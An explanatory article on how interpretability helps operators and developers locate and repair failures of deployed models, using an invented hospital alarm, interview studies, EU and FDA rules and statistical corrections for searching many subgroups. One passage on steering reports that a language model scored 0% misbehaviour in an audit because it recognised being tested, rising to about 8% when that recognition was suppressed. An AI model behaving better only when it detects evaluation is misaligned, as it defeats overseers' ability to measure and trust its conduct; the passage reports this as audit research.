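# Using interpretability to find and fix the failures of deployed AI models, with human experts deciding

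## What an operator has to find out about a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. It is needed because most modern models contain no readable rules. Developers fit them to examples by adjusting thousands of numbers, or billions in a large language model, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one patient's record produced a high risk score and another's did not. Hospitals, grid operators, weather services and banks still use such models because they work well on average. Nurses who answer a model's alarms and fraud analysts who freeze accounts that a model scored as suspicious are responsible for what happens next, in some fields by law. They need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, why, and what anyone can do about it.

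An *operator* is a person who acts on a model's output in their work and is responsible for the result. A *deployed model* is one whose outputs already inform real decisions. The operator sees one output at a time, along with information the model never receives, such as a patient's colour, a relative's remark or a sensor that has fallen off. Operators can disregard an output, and in some systems they can change a setting. The *developer*, who built the model, can see its training data, its internal numbers and its record on thousands of past cases, and can change any of it, but is rarely present when the output is used. The affected person (the patient, borrower or customer) usually sees only the decision, and can contest it or supply better data.

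*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) divides the roles more finely, into six. It separates the person who runs the system from the "executor" who makes the decision. At a bank, a clerk runs the loan model, while senior staff set the rule that turns a score into an offer. In a clinic, one doctor often does both jobs, and Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the patient, who chooses the treatment, is also an executor. "Operator" in the broad sense covers both jobs.

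People in different positions ask different questions about the same model. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, imagine a classifier that predicts whether an abalone, a farmed shellfish, is old enough to harvest. Its developers ask which shell measurements drive the predictions overall and where the model fails. Farm staff ask why a particular lot was classified as "not ready" and which measurement would change that prediction. Auditors ask whether the model treats subpopulations consistently over the years. But job titles are only a rough guide to these needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for confusing what a person knows with what that person needs. The criticism is fair, since a nurse with twenty years on a kidney ward and a doctor in the first week of training are both operators.

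### An alarm that is right 92% of the time

In a hypothetical hospital, a model sounds an alarm when it predicts that a patient will deteriorate within a day. The hospital checks one output for each of 10,000 patients, counting silence as correct if the patient does not deteriorate in that time, and finds that 9,200 outputs (92%) are correct. For the 400 patients on dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood when the kidneys cannot, 260 outputs (65%) are correct.

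Dialysis patients are a *failure region* for this alarm: a describable set of inputs on which the model does markedly worse than it does overall. "Describable" matters. The 800 patients the alarm got wrong also form a set, with an accuracy of zero, but nobody could tell in advance who belongs to it. The *performance gap* of a region is the model's accuracy on all cases minus its accuracy in the region:

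$$\text{gap} = 92\% - 65\% = 27 \text{ points}$$

A gap that wide barely shows in the average, because the region is small. On the other 9,600 patients the alarm is right 8,940 times, or 93.1%, so its lower accuracy on dialysis patients lowers the average by about one point. A developer who watches only the average has no reason to look further. Algorithms can search the records for such groups. A group that an algorithm proposes is called a *slice*, and it is only a candidate until somebody checks it.

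A nurse on this ward might want to know whether the output on the screen is wrong, for what kind of patient the alarm fails, or why it fails for those patients. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

Suppose the hospital has found the region, which is patients on dialysis. A nurse who knows only that a patient is on dialysis should still expect the alarm's output to be right about two times in three. Across the 400 dialysis patients, following the alarm would be right 260 times, and doing the opposite would be right only 140 times. Knowing the region also gives no warning of the other 660 of the alarm's 800 errors, because those patients are not on dialysis.

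Conversely, a doctor may be certain that one alarm is false because the laboratory mixed up two blood samples. That settles the case but reveals nothing about dialysis patients or any other group.

The operator also has to find out why the model fails. Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, runs high in nearly everyone on dialysis, and the model may treat the high reading as a sign of sudden kidney failure. Alternatively, the training data may have included too few dialysis patients. Or the hospital's records may log routine transfers to the dialysis unit as deteriorations, in which case the alarm may be better than 65% and the records need fixing. The count of 260 out of 400 is consistent with all three explanations. Knowing the cause also doesn't identify the region where the model fails, since a heavy weight on creatinine may be what makes the alarm good for most patients.

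### What people can change, and who can change it

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists what users do in response to information about an AI system. They correct data, edit a response, consult a colleague, ask for support, or modify how the algorithm operates. For the failures of a deployed model, the main adjustments range from changes the operator makes to changes the developer makes.

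| Adjustment | Who can usually make it | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Operator | A nurse examines the patient and disregards the alarm |
| Correct a forecast | Operator | A doctor lowers a predicted risk from 70% to 40% before handover |
| Move a threshold | The operator's organisation | For dialysis patients the alarm sounds above 80% risk instead of 50% |
| Route a class of cases to people | The operator's organisation | Doctors assess dialysis patients without the alarm |
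| Change a prompt | Whoever configures a language model | The instructions for a record-summarising model gain a line about dialysis |
| Edit a component | Developer | An engineer weakens the part of the model that responds to creatinine |
| Collect data and retrain | Developer, with the hospital's records | The next version learns from several thousand dialysis patients |

Overriding an output or correcting a forecast affects one case and leaves the alarm unchanged for the next dialysis patient. The other adjustments are *tuning*, which means any change to a deployed model or its use in response to a diagnosed failure. Each adjustment requires different knowledge. An override requires a judgement about that one output, and the danger is *overreliance*, which means following a model's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. Routing requires a description of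 the region where the model fails, but not an explanation of why it fails there. It is a form of *selective prediction*, which means withholding a model's output where it is likely to be wrong and leaving those cases to people. To move a threshold, the hospital must know which way the alarm errs, because a higher threshold helps if most of the 140 errors are false alarms and does harm if most are missed deteriorations. To edit a component, the hospital must know the cause of the failure, because otherwise the edit is a guess.

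Tuning can also spoil outputs that were right. The *fix rate* of a repair is the share of wrong outputs that it corrects, and the *break rate* is the share of right outputs that it spoils. If retraining corrects 70 of the 140 wrong outputs on dialysis patients and spoils 26 of the 260 right ones, the fix rate is 50% and the break rate is 10%. Accuracy on these patients rises from 65% to 76%, which is 44 more right outputs. But if the same retraining also spoils 1% of the 8,940 right outputs on everyone else, and fixes nothing there, it adds 89 wrong outputs and the hospital ends up with more errors overall. Locating a failure, acting well on a single case and improving the model therefore each need their own evidence.

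### Ways of looking inside

**Glass-box models** are simple enough in form for a person to read the whole input-output rule. The standard example is the generalized additive model, which *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) writes as

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j)$$

Here the output $y$ is a constant plus one term for each input, and each $f_j$ is a curve in a single variable. A kidney specialist could look at the plotted curve for creatinine and see the predicted risk rise over exactly the range where dialysis patients' values fall. *Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025) recounts a well-known real case from the computer scientist Rich Caruana's work on pneumonia: an additive model gave patients with asthma a *low* risk of dying, a correlation in the records that would be dangerous to act on. Glass-box models are useful to both operators and developers,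 and developers can build expert knowledge into them. For instance, Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, let the modeller require that a curve never fall as its input rises, with a modest loss of accuracy. But a visible rule can still be unreadable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that widely used models of this kind, once they include terms for pairs of variables, learn surfaces too jagged for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge. Koike instead restricts each pair to one simple bump-shaped function, which roughly matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six benchmarks.

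**Feature attribution** explains one output at a time without changing the model. It is a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning that a separate method produces it after training, and it gives each input feature a share of the credit for the output. Suppose the alarm's average risk score is 0.20 and one dialysis patient scores 0.59. An attribution might divide the 0.39 difference into +0.31 for creatinine, +0.06 for heart rate, +0.04 for age and −0.02 for temperature. A nurse who knows why this patient's creatinine is high now has a reason to doubt the alarm, though the attribution alone does not show that the alarm is wrong. Forecasters use the same tools to test whether a weather model depends on physically plausible factors, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), but people affected by the forecast are unlikely to look at attribution maps. Different methods can give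 incompatible explanations of the same model, which Müller and colleagues cite as the "disagreement problem". *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) also notes from earlier studies that an explanation that does not suit its reader can lead to misplaced reliance even when it is technically correct.

**Concept bottleneck models** first predict named concepts, then compute the answer from those concepts alone. They are meant for experts who already think in these concepts. An alarm built this way might display "acute kidney injury: yes". If a doctor knows this is wrong and changes it to "no", the risk score falls. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones, a group at a time, and its models became more accurate with each group. This improvement depends on the model using the concepts for what they mean. Often the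 concept layer also carries information about the answer that the concept labels do not contain, a fault known as leakage. A doctor's correction then removes this extra information, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that accuracy may drop as a result. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), setting every concept to its true value raised accuracy in three kinds of model but sharply lowered it in a fourth, so an operator's accurate corrections could make the answer worse.

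**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model gave the wrong answer. In one setting, a probe recovered the right answer from the final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to tell sound from faulty reasoning while the model was still writing. The probes scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and they scored 0.79 at the first step, before any error appeared in the text. The models' stated confidence barely differed between wrong and right reasoning, averaging 4.55 out of 5 on wrong reasoning and 4.87 on right.

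Such a probe could warn an operator about individual cases, but how much it adds to what the model's output already shows is in dispute. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found, in a verification task, that most of the probes' apparent advantage was already present in the model's output margin, roughly how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. Shifting a threshold recovered much of that advantage without access to the model's internals. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) likewise found that probes on six code-writing models did not consistently outperform ordinary confidence scores. It therefore makes sense to compare a probe with the best confidence score available from outside the model, because the model's written statements about its own certainty are too weak a baseline.

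**Steering** means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is a tool for developers. In a 2025 audit of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, its developer Anthropic measured a misbehaviour rate of 0%, because the model could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the activation pattern associated with recognising a test, the measured rate rose to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) present this as a model of useful work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Steering has been less successful at correcting a model's mistakes. It brought no reliable improvement in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* transplanted activations from correct reasoning into faulty reasoning, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to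 zero. The activations did signal that something was wrong, but that signal did not provide a way to correct the cause.

### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether interpretability work succeeds. The work is actionable if it yields insights that "inform or guide actions" toward goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a human decision that would not have happened without the insight. By this definition, an attribution shown beside an alarm is not actionable if the nurse would have ignored the alarm anyway.

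They grade work along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, and *validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps. "The model encodes kidney function in its middle layers" is low on both. "Raise the threshold to 80% for dialysis patients" is concrete and untested. The same advice with a trial behind it, counting the false alarms it removed and the deteriorations it missed, is high on both. They also ask researchers to name the audience, because the five they list can do different things:

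| Audience | A decision open to them | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Clean up training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of single data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the reasoning; refine their workflow | Explanations in the terms of their field |
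| End users | Trust an output or override it | A plain rationale, and controls they can use |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance | Summaries of the whole system |

An operator is usually both a domain expert and an end user, and much of the research is not useful to either. Orgad and colleagues note that most methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which the makers of the strongest commercial models do not release. They also criticize researchers for tending to compare interpretability methods only with one another. In a benchmark that compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), prompting and fine-tuning often performed better.

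"Concrete" is still a vague word. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* would make it more precise by calling a task concrete once someone has written down the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the person sees and the rule for scoring the result. For such a task, the *value of information* is the best achievable average score with a piece of information minus the best achievable without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) sets out this definition formally.

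The value of knowing where a model fails depends on what the operator is allowed to do with that knowledge, as the invented alarm shows. Suppose the nurse can either follow the alarm's output or do the opposite, and scores one point for each patient handled correctly. Suppose also that the alarm errs equally often whether it sounds or stays silent. With no further information, the nurse does best by following it every time, which scores 9,200 points. Learning which patients are on dialysis changes neither the best policy nor the score, because the alarm is still right about 65% of those patients. But if the nurse can also call a doctor who is right about 85% of patients, whether or not they are on dialysis, it becomes best to call the doctor for the dialysis patients. The doctor gets 340 of them right where the alarm got 260, which raises the total to 9,280.

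Hullman also concludes that the usual explanations give an ideal reasoner no information beyond what is already in the inputs and outputs, because they are computed from the model and its inputs. They can help only by letting real people, who are not ideal reasoners, use more of that information, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The objection to this approach is that nobody can predict which research will be useful. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) made this case before Orgad and colleagues published. Bau was responding to Nanda and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of problems with measurable feedback. Bau notes that Venetian glassmakers in 1600 were grinding lenses for spectacles, a practical trade. In 1609 Galileo pointed an improved spyglass at the sky, with no practical problem to solve, and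 found the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great astronomical questions of his day, Bau agreed and amended the text.

Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree. They want the field to track actionability, but they do not ask every paper to deliver it. One of their own examples favours Bau. A 2021 finding that certain layers of a language model behave like a lookup memory came with no recommended action, yet it later led to methods for editing what a model has stored. The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features that people can try to name, supports the other side. The team spent much of 2024 on them, improving technical scores whose practical meaning was unclear. Probes built on those features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data when the team tested them.

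Bau makes a good argument about what researchers should be free to study, but it doesn't show that a given tool will help a nurse. That claim needs validation even if the tool came from curiosity-driven research. Interpretability work also seems to be moving toward practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, long devoted to fully understanding neural networks, now concentrates on work likely to matter for safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* argues for combining practical and basic research by starting from a practical problem and trying to understand it deeply.

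*Is interpretability for control or for science*, by a researcher who works on additive models, instead attributes the bottleneck to too few domain experts taking part. Recognizing that the asthma finding was misleading took medical knowledge, and the author doubts that anyone could easily automate that step.

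## What operators say they need and what the law requires

Interviews, mostly with developers, are the main source on what people need from explanations of a model. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare, manufacturing and transport. Seventeen described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and one was a medical doctor. Much of what the study reports about operators is therefore what developers believe operators want.

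Hong and colleagues sorted the people who work with a model into builders (developers), breakers and consumers (operators). *Model breakers* know the field well enough to notice when a model behaves wrongly, though they may know little about machine learning. Domain experts often do this job, bringing the kind of medical knowledge that exposed the asthma finding into a model's development. One person can hold more than one role, so a physician might criticise a model during development and later use it on patients.

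### What developers ask for

To check their models, the builders in 2020 looked for edge cases where they expected the model to be unsure or behave oddly, ranked the features that drove its predictions overall, and compared versions of the model on the same data. Many considered this comparison essential, although they had no established method for it. To explain single outputs, many had tried LIME and SHAP, two popular feature-attribution tools, but they were generally uneasy about both. A data scientist in finance got very different results from LIME on each run, depending on the random seed and the features included. A nurse who saw two conflicting LIME explanations of the same alarm would have no way to choose between them. The data scientist found SHAP consistent but would not call it good enough.

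Many problems appeared only after deployment. When a live model misbehaved, its builders first had to find out whether the fault was in the model or in the software that fed it data. A data engineer at a bank said it could take several days just to see the results of such a check. Looking inside the model does not help if the fault is elsewhere, for example if the invented hospital's records logged routine dialysis transfers as deteriorations.

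*A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports interviews with 13 practitioners about monitoring models in use. Their support for monitoring was to be expected, since they either built monitoring tools or needed them, and the lead author worked for Fiddler AI, a company that sells monitoring software. But they wanted the software only to find the subpopulations on which a model behaves unexpectedly, not to retrain the model by itself. They also wanted few false alarms. One said that anyone woken at midnight by a warning of drift (a change in the incoming data) would be angry to find there was none. Another described an app whose usage peaked every weekend, and asked how a monitor could distinguish that pattern from a real fault.

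Some of the interviewees' worries came from the mistaken belief that a monitoring system must be able to run every model it monitors. Shergadwala and colleagues point out that it can work from logs of inputs and outputs. A list of stated needs will include such mistakes about what a tool requires.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners to decide whether an image classifier was ready to deploy. In the scenario, a company wants to help blind people recognise the room they are in, and an intern has trained the classifier on photographs from the web. The researchers had planted faults. For example, televisions appeared in every living room in the training images and in no other room. The training photographs were also of professional quality, whereas users would take their own pictures at home. Participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of which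 rooms it confused and some sample images, and then described aloud what they would do.

Most of the 18 participants focused on the visible errors. Only two, both highly experienced, worried that the users' photographs would differ from the training images in ways such as brightness. Among participants with medium or high experience, three quarters discussed looking for hidden faults only when the interviewer prompted them. Only three participants tested their explanation of an error before acting on it. One of these would mask everything that wasn't white in a picture of a kitchen, to see whether the model was relying on that colour. Others typically changed the model and checked whether it improved, which is slower and can leave the cause unknown.

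The participants made little use of research tools. They mentioned almost none except saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and most used these to discuss the model's performance with other people. A few wished for tools they did not have. One wanted to divide 25 misclassified dining rooms "into smaller segments that I can understand", which is roughly what slice-finding algorithms do.

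People may be more careful with their own products than in an hour's conversation about a hypothetical one. But few thought of the hidden faults without help, and people rarely ask for a tool to find a kind of fault they haven't thought of.

### What operators ask for

Weather forecasters in Korea have judged tools built to their own profession's requirements. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied a neural network that uses radar images to predict no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. The researchers met for about a year with outside experts and the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, which had developed the model, and arrived at three requirements. Forecasters wanted to know how well the model performs in each type of rainfall, why it predicts that a rain cell will grow or fade,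 and how reliable the forecast is at a given place.

Kim and colleagues designed a display for each requirement. For the first, a second model assigns the current weather to one of five rainfall types that forecasters already use, and the screen shows how well the rain model has done on that type. For the second, a feature-attribution heatmap marks the parts of the radar image that influenced the forecast. For the third, the screen shows the model's confidence at each point on the map, corrected for overconfidence. For forecasts six hours ahead, the correction reduced the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 32 percentage points to less than one.

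Four forecasters at the national weather agency then tried prototypes of the interface. They said they trusted the predictions more when explanations came with them. But they found the heatmaps hard to understand. They also thought they were unlikely to use the heatmaps or the confidence display in practice, because they often have to decide quickly. They did not make that criticism of the record by rainfall type.

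Four people's ratings are weak evidence, and these four may not have been among those who set the requirements. Still, the confidence display was accurate and addressed a stated need, so their ratings are a reason not to treat a request as proof of usefulness. The study also did not measure whether anyone's forecasts improved. The model's F1 score for heavy rain, which combines missed rain and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.60 at one hour ahead to 0.13 at six, so a forecaster who trusts the six-hour prediction more because it comes with an explanation may well make worse decisions.

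Clinicians want reasons too, according to the people who build models for them. The technology chief of a company with a lung-cancer model told Hong and colleagues that physicians almost always ask for an explanation of a prediction. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features. They needed the prediction to come with the five things they had said they always look at, and it took several discussions to work out which information to show. The one physician in the study cared less about overall accuracy, which counts all errors equally, than about avoiding "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critically ill patient.

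The data scientist added that physicians would rather know what they could change about the patient, which a feature attribution cannot show. In the invented hospital, an attribution shows how much creatinine adds to a dialysis patient's risk score, but not whether lowering creatinine would prevent deterioration.

A bank's head of AI told Hong and colleagues that staff who meet loan applicants also want explanations that suggest how to turn a declined loan into an accepted one. An explanation can do this without revealing any fault in the model, because it tells the applicant what to change even when the refusal was correct. The bank's auditors, who have to check that the model is lawful, would need something else.

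In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) say that building managers must be able to understand why an AI system made a decision and to override it. They draw on two Austrian projects in which AI adjusts heating, ventilation and lighting. They argue that managers need this control because a poor decision wastes energy, makes people uncomfortable or wears out equipment, and nobody can undo this. Managers are also legally responsible for safety and comfort, and may have to explain a failure to tenants or regulators. Zech and colleagues add that managers who distrust a system will disable it. Disabling it prevents the system's errors but also loses its correct decisions.

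Zech and colleagues prefer control rules that are simple from the start over explanations added afterwards, which they regard as approximations. They also recommend that the system fall back on conservative fixed rules when its sensor data become too poor. This is selective prediction, except that fixed rules take over instead of a person. They draw on their own projects, which they had discussed with facility managers and other partners, but they did not formally interview or survey managers. They say their recommendations still need testing in real buildings.

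### Where the needs conflict

Developers learn most from patterns across many cases, while an operator has to deal with one case in limited time. The heatmaps in the Korean study were useful for finding patterns but poorly suited to judging a single case. Forecasters struggled to read individual maps, but when Kim and colleagues averaged the attributions over 75 samples, they found that each prediction depended mainly on radar data from within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km an hour, which they took as the maximum wind speed, crosses that distance in two and a half hours, so they concluded that the model's predictions for three hours ahead or more may be guesses. A forecaster could apply that warning without looking at a heatmap.

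The record of performance by rainfall type also helps with individual cases, because the software decides which type the current weather belongs to and the forecaster doesn't have to search. Its usefulness depends on how well the software sorts the weather and on the quality of the records. The model did best on inland cyclones at one hour ahead, but the year's labelled data contained only 24 examples of them. A forecaster who sees "performs best in this type of weather" on the screen should also see that number.

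One rejected output can also lead to a general repair. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people in the United States who develop optimisation models. These models choose the best plan, such as a delivery schedule or a staff roster, under a set of constraints, and do not make predictions. The developers show a proposed plan to the customer and wait for objections. One said that "99% of the time" the model lacked something, and the customer would point out that the plan was impossible for a reason no one had mentioned. The developer could then add the missing constraint, which would improve every later plan.

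This works because the customer can say what is wrong with the plan and the developer is there to hear it. A nurse who overrides an alarm may record no reason, and the developer may never learn that it happened. Even when the objection is clear, the cause can be hard to find. A developer in the study described having to work out which combination of data and constraints had produced a strange plan. The developers also rely on a commercial solver to search for the best plan, and they cannot see how it works. One tried adjusting its settings and found it "still like a black box".

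The study by Lawless and colleagues did not include the customers, so nobody asked them whether they wanted to spend time finding a developer's omissions or how many bad plans they had accepted without noticing.

Developers can also use more warnings than operators can. A developer looking for failures may be glad to have a hundred doubtful slices, since discarding the wrong ones takes little effort. A nurse who received the same hundred warnings would soon learn to ignore them all. The nurse would also learn to ignore a confidence display that marked half the cases as uncertain, even if it was right about every one.

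### What the EU expects of a person in charge

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns several of these requests into legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

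| What the overseer must be able to do | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | The nurse knows that the alarm is right for only 65% of dialysis patients |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | The nurse examines the patient before accepting that silence means safety |
| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse knows that creatinine raised the score and why it is high in this patient |
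| Decide not to use the system, or overrule it | A doctor disregards the alarm, or the ward stops using it for dialysis patients |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The ward switches the alarm off and goes back to scheduled checks |

Monitoring under the first of these includes "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". To overrule the system is to "disregard, override or reverse the output". A nurse can overrule an output after examining one patient, but to monitor the system, the nurse needs the hospital or the provider to count errors across many patients and share the result.

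Article 14 does not require an explanation for every output. It mentions available interpretation tools only as an example of what can help a person read the output correctly. It also sets no measure of success, such as the share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. A provider could supply an override button and a clear account of the system's limits, and the nurse might still accept most of the system's errors. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, one expert complained that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". The expert said that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result. Shergadwala and colleagues also cite earlier research on the limits of human oversight. Experiments are needed to show whether clinicians override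 models in the right places, since legal texts and interviews cannot establish this.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

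As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted one in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027. These include systems for credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

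One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

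The Act will also leave out some operators who have asked for help. Zech and colleagues say that the Act generally classifies building AI as low-risk, because thermal inertia and safety interlocks make dangerous failures rare. A building manager may be legally responsible for what the system does but unable to rely on Article 14 for the means to oversee it.

### Who may change the model

The right to overrule an output does not include a right to change the model. In the EU, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the obligations of a provider (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The same applies to a deployer who puts a system to a new, high-risk use or sells it under its own name. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original compliance assessment and it either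 affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A hospital should therefore be able to move the alarm's threshold within a range the provider has already assessed without taking on the provider's obligations. If it retrains the alarm on its own dialysis records, it may have to take on those obligations, including the paperwork and liability, which few hospitals are equipped to do.

The United States also allows for changes planned in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA explains how a manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it first applies to market the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their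 benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again. For the invented alarm, a plan might allow retraining on more dialysis patients, provided that accuracy on everyone else does not fall.

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency. These are recommendations, and they advise manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, performance, known limitations and, where available, logic. The known limitations would include the alarm's weakness on dialysis patients, if the manufacturer knew about it. A hospital that discovers the weakness first can report it and ask for a repair. In the meantime, it can have doctors assess those patients without the alarm, which requires no change to the model.

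## What statistics and theorems say about locating failures

Having doctors assess dialysis patients without the alarm helps only if the alarm really is less accurate for those patients. The hospital's evidence for this is a count from past records, which is weaker evidence than it looks if somebody searched thousands of groups to find this one, and weaker still if the group is small.

### Thousands of candidate regions

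Suppose a developer describes each patient by 20 yes-or-no features, such as "on dialysis" or "over 65", and looks for regions defined by up to three of them. Each condition fixes one feature at yes or no. There are 20 × 2 = 40 regions with one condition, 190 × 4 = 760 with two and 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 with three:

$$40 + 760 + 9{,}120 = 9{,}920$$

The developer tests every region at the 5% level, flagging a region if chance alone would produce a result that bad only 5% of the time. If the alarm were equally accurate for everyone, this search would still flag about 496 regions on average. Many regions share patients, so the false flags tend to come in clusters, but this doesn't change the average.

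The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each region must then pass at about the 0.0005% level, which keeps the chance of even one false flag in the search to at most 5%. But this stricter test misses more real failures. For example, it can miss a group of 40 patients for whom the alarm is right 80% of the time, compared with 92% overall. The alarm should make about 8 errors on such a group, where about 3 would be normal.

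| Candidates the developer corrects for | Errors needed among the 40 to flag the group | Chance of catching the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 71% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |
| 9,920 | 14 | 2% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the share of flags that are false, on average over many searches, and accepts that some will be. The developer ranks the regions by *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as bad, and finds the largest $r$ for which

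$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

Here $p_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th smallest p-value, $L$ is the number of regions and $q$ is the tolerated share of false flags. The developer then flags the $r$ regions with the smallest p-values. With 9,920 regions and $q$ at 10%, a region that passes alone needs a p-value of at most about 0.001%, but if 50 pass together, each needs at most about 0.05%.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, audited COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, using records of 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. For declaring groups safe, they recommend a stricter guarantee that covers all the groups at once, because they consider it worse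 to wrongly call a group safe than to wrongly flag one. That choice makes sense for a hospital too, as long as somebody checks the flags before acting on them.

Both corrections assume that the developer knows how many tests there will be. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the search tool Slice Finder, uses alpha-investing for searches where that number isn't known in advance. Each test uses up part of an allowance for error, and each discovery adds to it. The choice of test also matters. In simulations with skewed data, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found more of the true violations with its own test than with the standard t test, under the same correction.

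Statistical corrections cannot make up for a shortage of data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) simulated an audit with 80 cases for finding patterns, 80 for checking them and 10 candidate properties, one of which raised the error rate. When the property raised the rate by 10 percentage points, their procedure confirmed it in 3.3% of runs. The true difference had to reach about 36 points before the procedure confirmed it 80% of the time. With 41 candidates and 115 cases in total, the difference had to reach about 46 points. Finding nothing in an audit this small is therefore little evidence that a model has no weak regions.

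### Small groups

Narrow descriptions cover few people. If three features are unrelated and each applies to a tenth of the patients, only 10 patients in 10,000 have all three. The uncertainty in an accuracy $\hat\theta$ measured on $N$ cases is roughly

$$\text{95\% margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}$$

An accuracy of 65% measured on 40 patients has a margin of error of 15 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. With all 400 dialysis patients, the margin is just under 5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

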